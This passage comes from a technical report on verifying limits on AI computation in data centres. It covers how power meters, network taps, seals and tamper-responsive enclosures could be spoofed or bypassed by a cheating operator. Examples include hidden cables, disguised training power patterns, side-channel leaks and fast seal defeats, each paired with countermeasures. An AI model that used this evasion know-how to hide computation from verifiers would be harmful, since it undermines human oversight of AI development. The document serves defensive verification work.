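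The sensor's own emission also takes time to fade, in one example about 15 times as long as the attacker's. The sensor therefore calculates how its own signal should decay and subtracts this prediction from its measurements. It raises an alarm if the average squared difference exceeds a threshold.

Shoukry and colleagues tested the idea on a magnetic wheel-speed sensor in more than 30 experiments. At 10,000 samples a second, the sensor could reliably detect an attacker who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to stop transmitting. At 30,000 samples a second, it could detect one who needed only 100 to 200 microseconds. Commercial coils strong enough for such an attack are much slower than that. The sensor can also resume at low power after each silence, which makes the restart harder for the attacker to notice. Halving the amplitude quadruples the attacker's delay.

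*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could bypass the check completely on a real medical device, and concluded that no robust, general defence against such spoofing then existed. PyCRA also assumes that the attacker has no access to the sensor hardware and that the measured object is trustworthy, but in a data centre the prover owns that object.

A power meter emits nothing, but the verifier could adapt the idea by giving the meter a known load to measure. Suppose a sealed 600-watt heater sits on the rack's side of the meter and switches on and off at random. If someone has weakened the meter's response by 30 per cent, the heater will seem to draw only 420 watts. The rack's own power will fluctuate far more than this, so the verifier has to average many readings. If those fluctuations were 10 kW (an invented but plausible figure) and independent from one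 second to the next, 200,000 one-second readings, taken over a little more than two days, would measure the heater to within about 45 watts, which is precise enough to reveal the missing 180 watts.

The heater would expose a weakened transducer, or a wire that diverts a fixed share of the current around the meter. It would not expose a false signal that subtracts a constant amount, because turning the heater on or off would still change the reading by 600 watts. It also would not detect a separate cable that supplies some of the chips directly.

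### Measuring where the whole flow has to pass

To guard against a separate cable, the verifier can put the meter at a chokepoint that all the power has to pass through, which in the example hall is the main feeder. The reading then includes power used by equipment that does no AI work. Baker and colleagues point out that measuring a whole data centre may take only a few standard meters, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract what the other equipment uses, which adds error. Measuring each chip separately would avoid this, but it might mean redesigning servers to fit a measuring part between every chip and its power supply.

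A measurement at a chokepoint is only as reliable as the verifier's knowledge that no other entrance exists. An inspector who knows the building has a fair chance of finding another power feed, because its conductors are thick and have to come from a switchboard, a generator or a large battery. At 415 volts, a common three-phase supply voltage, a 120 kW rack draws about 170 amperes through each of three conductors, each about a centimetre thick.

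Joint monitoring of the portals through which equipment enters and leaves a data centre makes it harder to move chips from a metered rack to an unmetered room. Scher and Thiergart, who suggest this measure, think existing fences and cameras would probably suffice if both parties could watch them. They rate it as highly feasible within two years and cite as a precedent the continuous monitoring arrangements of START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

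### Adding up the power in the hall

Meters at both the feeder and the racks allow a conservation check. The power through the feeder must equal the power reaching the racks plus the power used by the cables and other equipment on the same supply. If a rack sensor reads low while the feeder meter reads correctly, the sum will fall short of the feeder reading.

Whether the verifier can recognise the difference depends on the meters' errors. Suppose each rack meter has an independent error of 0.5 per cent, or 600 watts at full load. Some meters will read high and others low, so most of the error cancels. The typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of meters:

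600 W × √1,000 ≈ 19 kW.

One hidden rack draws 120 kW, more than six times this amount, so the check would easily expose it if these were the only errors.

The feeder meter is a single instrument, so its error does not average out. A bias of 0.2 per cent on 120 MW is 240 kW, enough to hide two racks, and better rack meters would not reduce it. Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the rack meters share.

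Power losses add to the uncertainty. If cables and transformers between the feeder and the racks lose 1 per cent of the power, or 1.2 MW, a verifier who knows this loss only to within 10 per cent has to allow for another 120 kW.

The verifier can separate some of these causes by watching how the gap changes with the load. When the hall drops to half load, a feeder bias that accounted for 240 kW accounts for only 120 kW. Cable losses depend on the square of the current, so they fall to about a quarter. Two hidden racks running at full power would still draw 240 kW. The prover could slow the hidden racks along with the declared ones, but this would delay the secret job. More directly, the verifier can periodically put a freshly calibrated meter on the feeder and compare the two readings.

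Power from a secret second supply would appear in neither total. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the site's heat output. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling system still has to remove the heat from a hidden supply. Removing 120 MW with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2.9 tonnes of water per second. An error of 0.1 °C in the temperature difference would correspond to 1.2 MW, the power of ten racks. The heat check is therefore much coarser than the electrical one, but it covers power that bypasses the meters.

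### From watts to computation

The agreement limits computation, but even a perfectly correct power reading doesn't fully determine how much computation the prover did, because the prover controls how much it gets from each joule. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a perfect meter that nobody can forge and calculates how much secret work it would still fail to exclude. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where they are in memory and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter outside the chip measures.

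A cheating prover can run its declared work as efficiently as possible, while the verifier has to allow for an honest prover who runs the same work inefficiently. The energy saved is available for secret work. The energy budget therefore permits up to

[(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ *r*_secret

hidden operations. Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *r*_secret is the lowest energy per secret operation. Spare overhead energy is what the prover can save on things like fans and idle circuits. The secret work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

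Using measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The limit can exceed 1 because secret work may use a faster number format. It assumes that every factor favours the prover at once, which may be impossible in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest set of extra conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions. If newer chips behaved the same way, this lower limit would equal the output of 59 racks in the example hall, far more than the two that a biased feeder meter could hide.

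The result applies mainly to racks that are declared busy. If the declared work is zero, the largest term in the formula disappears, and only the overhead can hide undeclared work. A power meter is therefore much better at confirming that a rack is idle than at confirming how much work a busy rack has done.

A power meter may also be good at recognising the type of work. During large-scale training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter for a whole facility could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations,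 but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

The main model in that work assumes that everything between the chips and the meter passes the power on unchanged. Batteries or capacitors there, which would belong to the prover, could smooth out the rhythm. The method also needs at least two readings a second, which conflicts with limiting a sensor to one reading a minute to protect the prover's secrets. The sensor could do the analysis inside its enclosure and send only the result, but both sides would then have more software to check.

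### Keeping data from going around the taps

Bypassing a network tap takes far less material than bypassing a power meter. An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and fits inside almost any solid object, and data can also leave without a cable. MIRI's May 2026 side-channel study examines how tightly a verifier could limit such leaks when the prover is a state willing to hide transmitters inside its servers.

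The study relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. If the band is 1 GHz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, the capacity is a billion bits per second. To reduce the capacity to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, a ratio of −62 decibels.

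Each channel needs a defence, except those too slow to matter, such as magnetic signals through metal, which reached at most about 100 bits per second in published tests.

| Route around the tap | Rate in the study, bits per second | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming and a receiver |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 over 6 metres | Metal sheets and a microphone |
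| Vibration in solids | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Power cables | Several million | Filters and added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Earthing, and a tank where the water falls through air |
| Hidden or misused optical fibre | Millions (estimate) | Inspection, or equipment that receives and resends all light signals |

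MIRI combines four layers. Inspectors look for parts that a server doesn't need, such as ultrasonic transmitters. Shielding weakens the signals from any they miss. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, with more sheets between the racks, and cables, air and water enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Inside, jammers produce unpredictable noise, which raises N. The receivers force the prover to transmit very faintly.

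Jamming would normally stop the verifier's own receivers from picking up signals. One solution is to pause the jammer at random moments, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react. PyCRA relies on the same physical delay. The other solution is to give the receiver a copy of the noise to subtract. Ordinary radios have removed 39 decibels of known noise this way.

Power cables show why filtering has to be combined with added noise. A filter has to let the supply current through, and commercial filters also pass frequencies of some thousands of hertz. With a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, one cable could carry about 67,000 bits per second, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack group could carry 4.3 million. MIRI estimates that added noise, with a receiver that subtracts it, would cut this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 30 bits per second each,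 the 64 cables would leak about 1,900 bits per second in total.

That is within the study's tolerance of a few thousand bits per second. However, the example hall would contain 125 such groups. If each leaked 5,000 bits per second and the prover could collect all the signals, the total would be 625,000 bits per second, enough to extract a 70-billion-parameter model in about ten days instead of three years. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole building, or the outer perimeter has to block the signals that leak from the enclosures.

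The study estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks, which cost about $4 million each. Parts for the example hall would cost $4.4 million to $19 million. These figures come from three weeks of desk research, and nobody had built a prototype. MIRI expects that parties to an agreement would want to build one and have experts attack it before relying on the design. It found mass-produced power filters especially hard to price, and it was unsure whether even taking equipment apart would reveal the best-hidden transmitters. The estimate also excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to search them would cost about $40 million, more than twice the highest estimate for the entire hall.

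## Choosing seals and passive enclosures

A seal on the lid is the cheapest way to show whether anyone has opened a rack sensor. A tamper-indicating enclosure also shows whether anyone has tried to get in through the walls, but it costs more and gives the inspector more surface to examine. The two work best together, since most enclosures have a lid that needs a seal.

Smartt and Gastelum sort enclosures by size, from the body of a seal or instrument, through containers and cabinets, to whole rooms. Small enclosures are generally easier to check by eye, because a cabinet may stand against a wall that hides its back, and a small mark on a large panel is easy to miss. If the facility owns a container, the operator may forbid coatings or alterations, whereas inspectors can build their own from whatever material shows damage best. A rack sensor is small and would not belong to the facility, so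 it is close to the easiest case.

The survey also classifies enclosures by how they register an intrusion. Some have a shell that shows damage. Others log an event, such as a break in a circuit, or monitor conditions inside, such as darkness or air pressure. Logging and monitoring usually need power and an authenticated record. An inspector may read the result by eye, from a sensor's signals, or with an instrument that compares the wall with an earlier measurement. One such instrument induces small electric currents, called eddy currents, in a metal wall. Drilling, plugging or re-welding the wall changes these currents, so the method suits metal cabinets that the host owns and will not let anyone modify.

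A passive seal or enclosure needs no electricity, so it has no battery to run down and keeps working through a power cut. However, the verifier learns nothing from it until someone inspects it. With quarterly inspections, evidence of tampering would go unseen for about six weeks on average.

Inspectors also need to be able to tell that a seal is the original, because the prover could otherwise replace it with a copy. Serial numbers are easy to forge, so the better designs carry a random pattern that even the manufacturer could not reproduce.

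### Loop seals

The IAEA has used much the same metal seal since the 1960s. A wire passes around the item, or through a hasp on its door, and its ends meet inside a brass and copper capsule the size of a coin. A random pattern of scratches and solder on the inside surface identifies the capsule, and technicians photograph this pattern before the seal goes into the field. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how the inspector later examines the wire, cuts it and takes the whole seal back to Vienna. Staff there compare the inside with the photographs, and a substitute capsule would have the wrong markings. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021.

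The drawback is that the inspector leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was genuine. The IAEA's newer field verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, solves this problem. When fitting one, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader and enters the seal's location. On a later visit, the inspector uses the reader to take new photographs for comparison. The agency was making these seals for pilot use in 2022 and planned to replace all its metal seals with them eventually.

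A loop seal threaded through the rack sensor's clamp and around the power cable could also show whether anyone had moved the sensor to a different cable, but it would not protect the sensor's walls.

### Brittle bodies and coatings

Two US laboratories, Savannah River and Sandia, designed a ceramic seal to replace the metal one. Its body is alumina, a hard ceramic that breaks instead of opening and is difficult to repair invisibly. Krementz, Brinkman and colleagues describe a transparent fluorescent coating for the outside in *Development of a Ceramic Tamper Indicating Seal*. The inspector shines an ultraviolet torch on the seal, and a gap in the glow suggests cutting or drilling, so the inspector should look more closely. The team also tried a conductive coating, because a scratch would change its electrical resistance, but dropped it because ordinary knocks in a working plant would have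 caused false alarms.

The team tested a laser scanner for identifying each seal. It turns reflections from the rough ceramic surface into a string of bits, and its software compares two scans by the share of bits that agree. Scans of different surfaces agree on 50 to 55 per cent of bits, about what chance would give. Scans of the same surface should agree on more than 65 per cent, and preferably more than 80. If a scan contained 1,000 independent bits (an invented figure), chance would typically move the result by only about 1.6 percentage points, so an accidental match at 65 per cent would be practically impossible. This does not rule out a deliberate copy of the surface.

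The scanner was less dependable in practice. In early trials it could not identify the ceramic bodies consistently, and the team found that they needed a rougher surface. The seal also had to sit within 1 millimetre and half a degree of its earlier position. Agreement between scans taken before and after coating fell below 60 per cent, so the reference scan should come after the last coating. Krementz and colleagues planned to scan a random sample of returned seals in a laboratory, while electronics inside each seal would prove its identity on site.

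Glass works on the same principle as ceramic, and the IAEA has developed a prototype glass seal. Anodised aluminium is tougher, and a cut through its oxide surface exposes the different-looking metal underneath. Some IAEA surveillance cameras have anodised aluminium housings. The agency also powder-coats some equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to see. In all these cases, the inspector needs to know what the surface looked like at installation, because an old scratch and a repaired hole can look alike.

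### Random patterns in resin and plastic

Some seal bodies contain randomly placed and angled flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral. The inspector uses a reader to record the flakes' positions and angles when installing the seal. Drilling into the body permanently disturbs the flakes, so a single comparison with the original record tests both whether the seal is the original and whether it is intact. Smartt and Gastelum think this is practical for a small body but not for a large cabinet panel, where the disturbed area would be too small a part of the whole.

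Bartberger's *Passive Tamper-Indicating Secure Container* describes a container that Sandia was developing in the early 1990s, with an anodised aluminium box held about half an inch inside a clear plastic one. The inspector can see nearly every outer surface of the metal box without opening anything. The plastic box closes permanently, and the designers were testing coatings for its inner surface that would peel away and leave a visible bubble if someone tried to get through the plastic. Both boxes would carry random markings, which the inspector would photograph before use.

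The aluminium also has a pattern that shows only under ultraviolet light, which the clear plastic blocks, so an attacker can't see the pattern to copy it without first breaking in. The inspector sees it only at the end, after sawing the plastic open for a laboratory examination. Sawing takes less than three minutes, and the inspector can cut almost anywhere, so the attacker can't hide a repair by placing it where the cut will be. Because each full inspection destroys a plastic box, the verifier would have to reserve full inspections for a sample of sensors.

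Subtle damage is easy to miss in any design that relies on visual inspection, and Smartt and Gastelum ended a presentation of their survey by calling for new technologies with "obvious visual responses." Sandia's Puck seal is one attempt to provide such a response. Its body is a clear disc about 3 centimetres across, filled with coloured beads. Piercing the shell or pulling out the wire lets in oxygen, which permanently turns the beads black. The random arrangement of the beads identifies the seal.

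White, Parada and colleagues (2024) report in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that of 83 test seals, one darkened by itself and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. The rest survived drops from 3 metres. But they darkened noticeably within four days at 55 °C, and after three or four months at room temperature some were dark enough to look tampered with. The team traced the ageing to the rubbery plugs through which the wire enters. If the example hall used these prototypes, an inspector on a quarterly visit might find that hundreds of untouched seals looked tampered with.

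### Optical fibre

Optical fibre can form the loop of a seal or run through the walls of an enclosure. In one passive seal, the loop is a bundle of acrylic fibres in random positions. According to American City & County's *Layered fiber optics help secure storage and transmission of hazardous materials*, a reader photographs the cut ends of the bundle, and the pattern is different for every seal.

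Other loop seals send pulses of light around the fibre and register an opening when the light stops arriving. They need power, but they can show when the loop was opened as well as whether it was. The IAEA (2016) describes electronic seals that record the time, date and duration of each opening in encrypted memory. The operator may open and close such a seal for legitimate work, and the inspector later compares the record with the work the operator declared. That would be useful in a data hall, where technicians sometimes need to reach the cables behind a rack. Williams, Britt and Humble warn in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal* that the light signal in conventional fibre seals can be spoofed, and they propose a seal that would detect spoofing through quantum effects.

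#### The PNNL fibre enclosure

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has worked on embedding optical fibre in enclosure walls since 1991. *Optical-Based Smart Structures for Tamper-Indicating Applications* (Sliva, Anheier and colleagues, 1996) describes the early versions, which were all powered. The first was a plastic box like a large matchbox, about 8 by 10 by 13 centimetres. The team embedded optical fibre in the walls between layers of ordinary fibre, which strengthened the box, hid the optical fibre and served as a decoy. Closing the drawer joined the optical fibre in the drawer to the optical fibre in the shell. A circuit sent an infrared signal around the whole path 20 times a second, and a beeper sounded if the signal stopped. Closing the drawer again reset the alarm, which was fine for a demonstration but would be unacceptable in a verification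 sensor.

The next version protected a video camera in a steel box, and a single test panel took 650 metres of fibre. Winding the turns closer together makes it harder to make a hole between them, but it takes more fibre. A rack-sensor enclosure measuring 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres has 0.1 square metres of surface, so it would need about 100 metres of fibre with turns 1 millimetre apart, or 200 metres with turns half a millimetre apart. Winding around the holes for the camera lenses left a band of the panel bare, and the team had to cover it with separate spiral discs of fibre. A rack sensor has the same problem wherever a cable passes through its wall.

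The sponsor cancelled the powered programme. *Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosures Incorporating Embedded Optical Fibre* (Wynn, White and colleagues, 2011) introduced an unpowered version, which PNNL was working on with AWE, the British nuclear weapons laboratory. The fibre is still in the wall, but the inspector has to bring a light source. If someone has cut the fibre, light no longer gets through. A repaired fibre may carry light again, but the joint usually scatters or absorbs some of it, so the inspector should compare the reading with one made at installation. The laboratories intended the enclosure for checking the dismantlement of nuclear weapons, where it might hold either a weapon component or the inspectors' own instruments. They also considered a second passive design in acrylic.

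An unbroken fibre shows that an enclosure is intact, but the host could have swapped the whole enclosure for another. *Fiber Optic Tamper-Indicating Enclosure (TIE); A Case Study in Authentication* (Tanner, Anheier and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team dealt with this problem. The team had already changed the physical design during development after exercises and advice from outside experts. In 2014 they concentrated on features that let inspectors confirm that the enclosure was their own and had stayed intact while the host held it. Much of the work was deciding how an inspector would check those features. The result was a passive enclosure for equipment left at a host's site, which is very close to what a rack sensor needs.

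### How seals performed when experts attacked them

The best-known evidence against seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and then reseal with the original or a copy, without inspectors noticing during a normal inspection. In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 designs they had studied, in 4.3 minutes on average and with equipment costing $56.

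The team kept adding seals, and *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives results for 244 designs and 393 attacks. Every seal was defeated, including some in nuclear use. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one practised person.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
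| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. At the median speed, one person could defeat the seals on all 1,000 racks in about 12 hours, so the labour would not be much of an obstacle for a prover.

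These results are less conclusive than they look, because only 7 per cent of the attacks went through rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 per cent went through informal blind tests. For 52 per cent, the team persuaded users with a demonstration or briefing. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team had no user to ask and relied on its own judgement. Real inspectors might have done better or worse. Johnston and Garcia (2002) acknowledge in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that tests are seldom realistic, partly because organisations send their best inspectors, who know to be suspicious. This would make seals look better than they are.

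The sample is also more informative about seals than about enclosures. The first 94 designs included 28 adhesive tapes, but only two secure containers and two passive fibre seals. The newer IAEA seal and the PNNL enclosure came later. The record doesn't show that a careful prover could defeat these two in 43 seconds, but it gives no reason to trust a new design until skilled people have attacked it.

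New Jersey's voting machines show what can happen when seals aren't properly inspected. The machines kept no paper record of each vote, and the state relied on seals to show whether anyone had replaced the software. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) followed the state's choices as an expert witness in a lawsuit over the machines. He lists eight conditions that seals must meet. Four concern the hardware: the seal must be in place whenever an attacker has access, block every way in, be hard to refit, and be hard to replace. The other four concern people. Someone has to keep protected records of which seal is where and inspect the seals against those records, the inspectors have to be trained, and something has to happen when they find a fault.

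Poll workers had recorded a seal number on only half of a sample of 50 results forms from the February 2008 primary. At two of the five polling places that Appel and his observers watched that November, workers left the seals on the floor. The state repeatedly changed the seals in response to criticism. One plan put six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston, who also testified, said he had never seen more than three on anything, even in nuclear safeguards, and that with so many, inspectors could not give each one enough attention. One of the proposed tapes left a sticky residue that could hide later tampering. In 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using its seals. The state missed the deadline, and by September it still had not chosen any seals.

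Unlike professional nuclear inspectors, New Jersey's poll workers had two hours of training for the whole job of running an election. The voting machines were also poorly suited to seals, because workers had to open them every year or two to change batteries that sat beside the software chips. Designers can avoid this problem in a rack sensor by putting anything that needs routine service outside the sealed space. But Appel thinks seals work best for a limited time against people with limited access, and the prover has access all year.

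### What better inspection and better seals can do

Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 per cent of the attacks and feasible but harder ones to another 27 per cent. The simple ones more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, observed that users almost never made the changes.

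Training is the most obvious way to make seal inspections more effective. Johnston wants inspectors to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they are checking, and to practise on samples that someone has already attacked. More thorough inspection also helps, up to a point. In their 2002 analysis, Johnston and Garcia graded 289 attacks by how thorough an inspection each would survive, from a routine check to state-of-the-art laboratory forensics. They knew of no method that would reveal about 15 per cent of the attacks (some 43). The others were detectable at least in principle, which is a good reason to send some seals to a laboratory.

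Stricter inspection brings more false alarms. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 seals, one of which the prover has replaced, and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the genuine ones. That produces about ten false alarms, so even if the inspector has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the replacement, an alarm has only about a one-in-twelve chance of being real. Inspectors therefore need to examine a rejected seal again, more carefully, before anyone makes an accusation. Seal readers that compare photographs should help, because they apply the same standard to every seal and store the images for others to examine.

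A different seal design can take some of the burden off the inspector. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the next visit, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a copy of the seal. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, proposes "anti-evidence" seals. At installation, the verifier stores secret information in the seal, and its presence later shows that nobody has opened the seal. Opening the seal immediately erases the information, and the attacker can't restore it without knowing what it was. One prototype sits inside the container and holds a code that changes over time in a way only the verifier can predict. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the current code and erases all later ones. The parts cost less than $8. Inspectors also have to report the code, so they can't claim to have checked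 a seal they never looked at.

Most sensor seals that erase a secret when opened would need electronics, and the secret is safe only if the attacker can't read it before the seal erases it. A sensor that erases its signing key when someone opens it works on the same principle. Johnston expects every seal, presumably including his own, to remain vulnerable to some attack.

Smartt argues in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that users should periodically change the type of seal they use, since adversaries keep working on the old ones. The IAEA's metal seal was in service for more than half a century. A verifier could write periodic changes into its contract, altering the random markings or the coating every few years without redesigning the sensor.

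For the rack sensor, the evidence favours a small enclosure that the inspector can examine from all sides, with a random pattern covering its surface and a loop seal fixing it to the cable. This could be enough for an agreement where cheating has to involve dozens of racks, but if cheating with a single rack would matter, the enclosure would also have to monitor itself.

| Option | What it covers | How the inspector reads it | Checked on site? | Main weakness |
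|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA metal loop seal | The opening or item inside the wire loop | Compares inside markings with photographs | Wire only; identity checked in Vienna | Slow result; the check requires removing the seal |
| Field verifiable passive seal | As above | Reader compares new and reference photographs | Yes | Does not protect the walls |
| Ceramic seal | The opening, and the seal's own body | Ultraviolet torch, electronics, laser scan | Yes, except the laser scan | Surface identification was unreliable in early trials |
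| Anodised or glass housing | The whole surface | By eye, against earlier photographs | Yes | Accidental damage; a good repair may escape notice |
| Reflective particles in resin | The body containing the particles | Reader compares the pattern | Yes | Impractical on large panels |
| Colour-changing seal (Puck) | The opening, and the seal's own body | By eye | Yes | Darkens with age and heat |
| Metal box inside a clear one | The whole surface, in two layers | By eye, then in a laboratory | Partly | Full inspection destroys the outer box |
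| Fibre loop with light pulses | The opening inside the loop | Log of openings and times | Yes | Needs power; open to spoofing |
| Passive fibre in the walls | The walls, as finely as the fibre spacing allows | Light sent through the fibre | Yes | Gaps at cable holes; no warning between visits |

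## Choosing an enclosure that monitors itself

An enclosure that monitors itself has to detect a hole while someone is making it and erase the signing key before anyone can copy it. Most commercial products detect holes with a conductive mesh in the walls. Newer designs derive the key from the mesh, or fill the interior with radio waves and detect changes in how the waves travel.

### Conductive meshes

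A mesh is a thin conducting track that winds back and forth to cover the whole inside of an enclosure. A circuit sends a small current through the track and measures the track's resistance. A drill that cuts the track stops the current, and one that pushes two parts of the track together shortens the current's path. Either event changes the resistance, and the circuit then erases the key.

The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. Suppose the tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide. In the worst case, a hole starts just inside the edge of one track and leaves a sliver of it intact. The hole must then span the rest of that track, the next gap and all of the next track before it is sure to cut one. Any hole 300 micrometres (0.3 millimetres) across therefore breaks the mesh. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure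 Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, used these dimensions and estimated that the finest commercial meshes have about the same limit. A drill that thin reaches only about 4.5 millimetres, so they left 7.4 millimetres between the outside of the cover and the circuit board.

Resistance depends only on the track, so an attacker could replace a section with a component of equal resistance. Measuring capacitance makes this harder. Capacitance is the charge that two nearby conductors store for a given voltage, and it depends on their shape, spacing and whatever is around them. The values in a fine mesh are so small that a repair, or even the touch of a probe, can change them noticeably.

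The monitoring circuit can respond only while it has power. If the sensor had no battery, the prover could switch off the rack, open the sensor and read the key from its memory. Battery-backed designs keep the circuit running at all times and hold the key in memory that loses its contents when the power stops. A flat battery therefore destroys the key. This is safe for the verifier, but the sensor stops working and the two sides can dispute who was at fault.

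A battery-backed device is also awkward to transport. The mesh has to be armed at the factory and stay armed during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration may be worse than anything in service. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs. One such product, IBM's 4765, is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, and a sensor beside a 120 kW rack would need a wider range.

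### How commercial security modules have fared

Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which are small computers in strong cases. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces how their protection developed. In the first modules, opening the lid cut the power to the key memory, so maintenance crews destroyed the keys whenever they changed the batteries, and bank staff had to load them again. Later modules also had light and tilt sensors, but a dishonest engineer could disable these on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better modules sealed everything sensitive in a solid block of epoxy and kept the batteries outside it. Epoxy alone did not stop a patient attacker, so manufacturers added a mesh to the best modules.

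Erasing a key completely is also difficult. A memory chip that has held the same key for years can retain traces of it, a risk that a verifier could reduce by changing each sensor's keys regularly. A very cold chip can keep its contents for seconds or minutes after the power stops, so good modules have temperature alarms.

IBM's 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, had four overlapping zigzag tracks in a plastic sheet. The surrounding resin was so chemically similar to the sheet that an attacker would have trouble finding the tracks. An aluminium shield inside this mesh and a filter on the power supply blocked electrical signals that might reveal the keys. Anderson and a group of students worked hard to attack the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way to defeat the hardware.

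*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* nevertheless mentions an older IBM module that somebody broke. The module was the 4758, and the weakness was in its software. Most owners ran a banking program called CCA on it, and Anderson and Mike Bond found flaws in the commands that CCA accepted. A programmer with access to the host computer could exploit these flaws to obtain keys. Anderson also describes software failures in modules from two other manufacturers, including one failure discovered in 2019, and says the known attacks on high-end modules have exploited logical rather than physical flaws.

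This is a good reason to give a power sensor very few commands. It is weaker evidence that a mesh would keep out a state, which would have far more money than a university group and no reason to publish its successes. The evidence is also limited because, in April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and neither company had published much about how its protection worked. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost may not matter much to a prover that needs to falsify only one sensor.

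### A cover that supplies its own key

Immler and colleagues built a protective cover that needs no battery. The device inside stores no key while it is off. Each time it starts, it derives the key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the cover's mesh. Engineers call a structure used in this way a physically unclonable function (PUF), because even its manufacturer can't produce a second one with the same irregularities.

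The cover is a flexible circuit board 14 centimetres square, with 16 transmitting electrodes on one layer and 16 receiving electrodes on another. The electrodes cross in 256 regions, each of which acts as a small capacitor.

1. **Check the electrodes.** The device tests every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. **Measure the cover.** It sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitting electrodes and measures what arrives at a receiving one. The two capacitors are nearly equal, at about 50 picofarads, so their signals almost cancel. What remains is the difference between them, at most about 0.13 picofarads. Eight pairs of transmitters and 16 receivers give 128 such values.
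3. **Compensate for temperature.** A change in temperature shifts all 16 values of a transmitter pair in much the same way, so the device subtracts their average.
4. **Digitise the values.** The device divides the possible range into 40 equal steps and replaces each value with the number of its step. At the factory, it also stored how far each value lay from the middle of its step. Correcting for this offset now puts the value back near the middle, where ordinary noise rarely pushes it into the next step.
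5. **Correct errors.** An error-correcting code repairs the few numbers that still come out wrong.
6. **Derive the key and unlock the device.** The device computes a key from the corrected numbers and decrypts its secrets with it. In a rack sensor, these would include the signing key. The encrypted secrets can sit in ordinary memory because they are useless without the cover.

Tests on 115 covers gave an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent per value at room temperature. At that rate, about one start in eight would contain an error among the 128 values, so the fifth step is necessary. The team also tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C, and typically no more than three to five values were wrong.

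A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one transmitter electrode and one receiver electrode. Cutting a transmitter spoils all 16 values of its pair, and cutting a receiver spoils eight values, one for each pair of transmitters. One value belongs to both sets, so at least 23 values change, which is more than the error correction can repair. In one cover that the team drilled, 47 values changed.

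Even an attacker who knew all the other values would have to guess the 23 missing ones. Immler and colleagues put their combined uncertainty at about 80 bits, or 10²⁴ combinations. That is normally enough, but this prover owns 72,000 AI chips. If each chip could test ten billion combinations a second (an invented but plausible figure), a full search would take about 50 years, or somewhat less because the error correction would tolerate a few wrong values.

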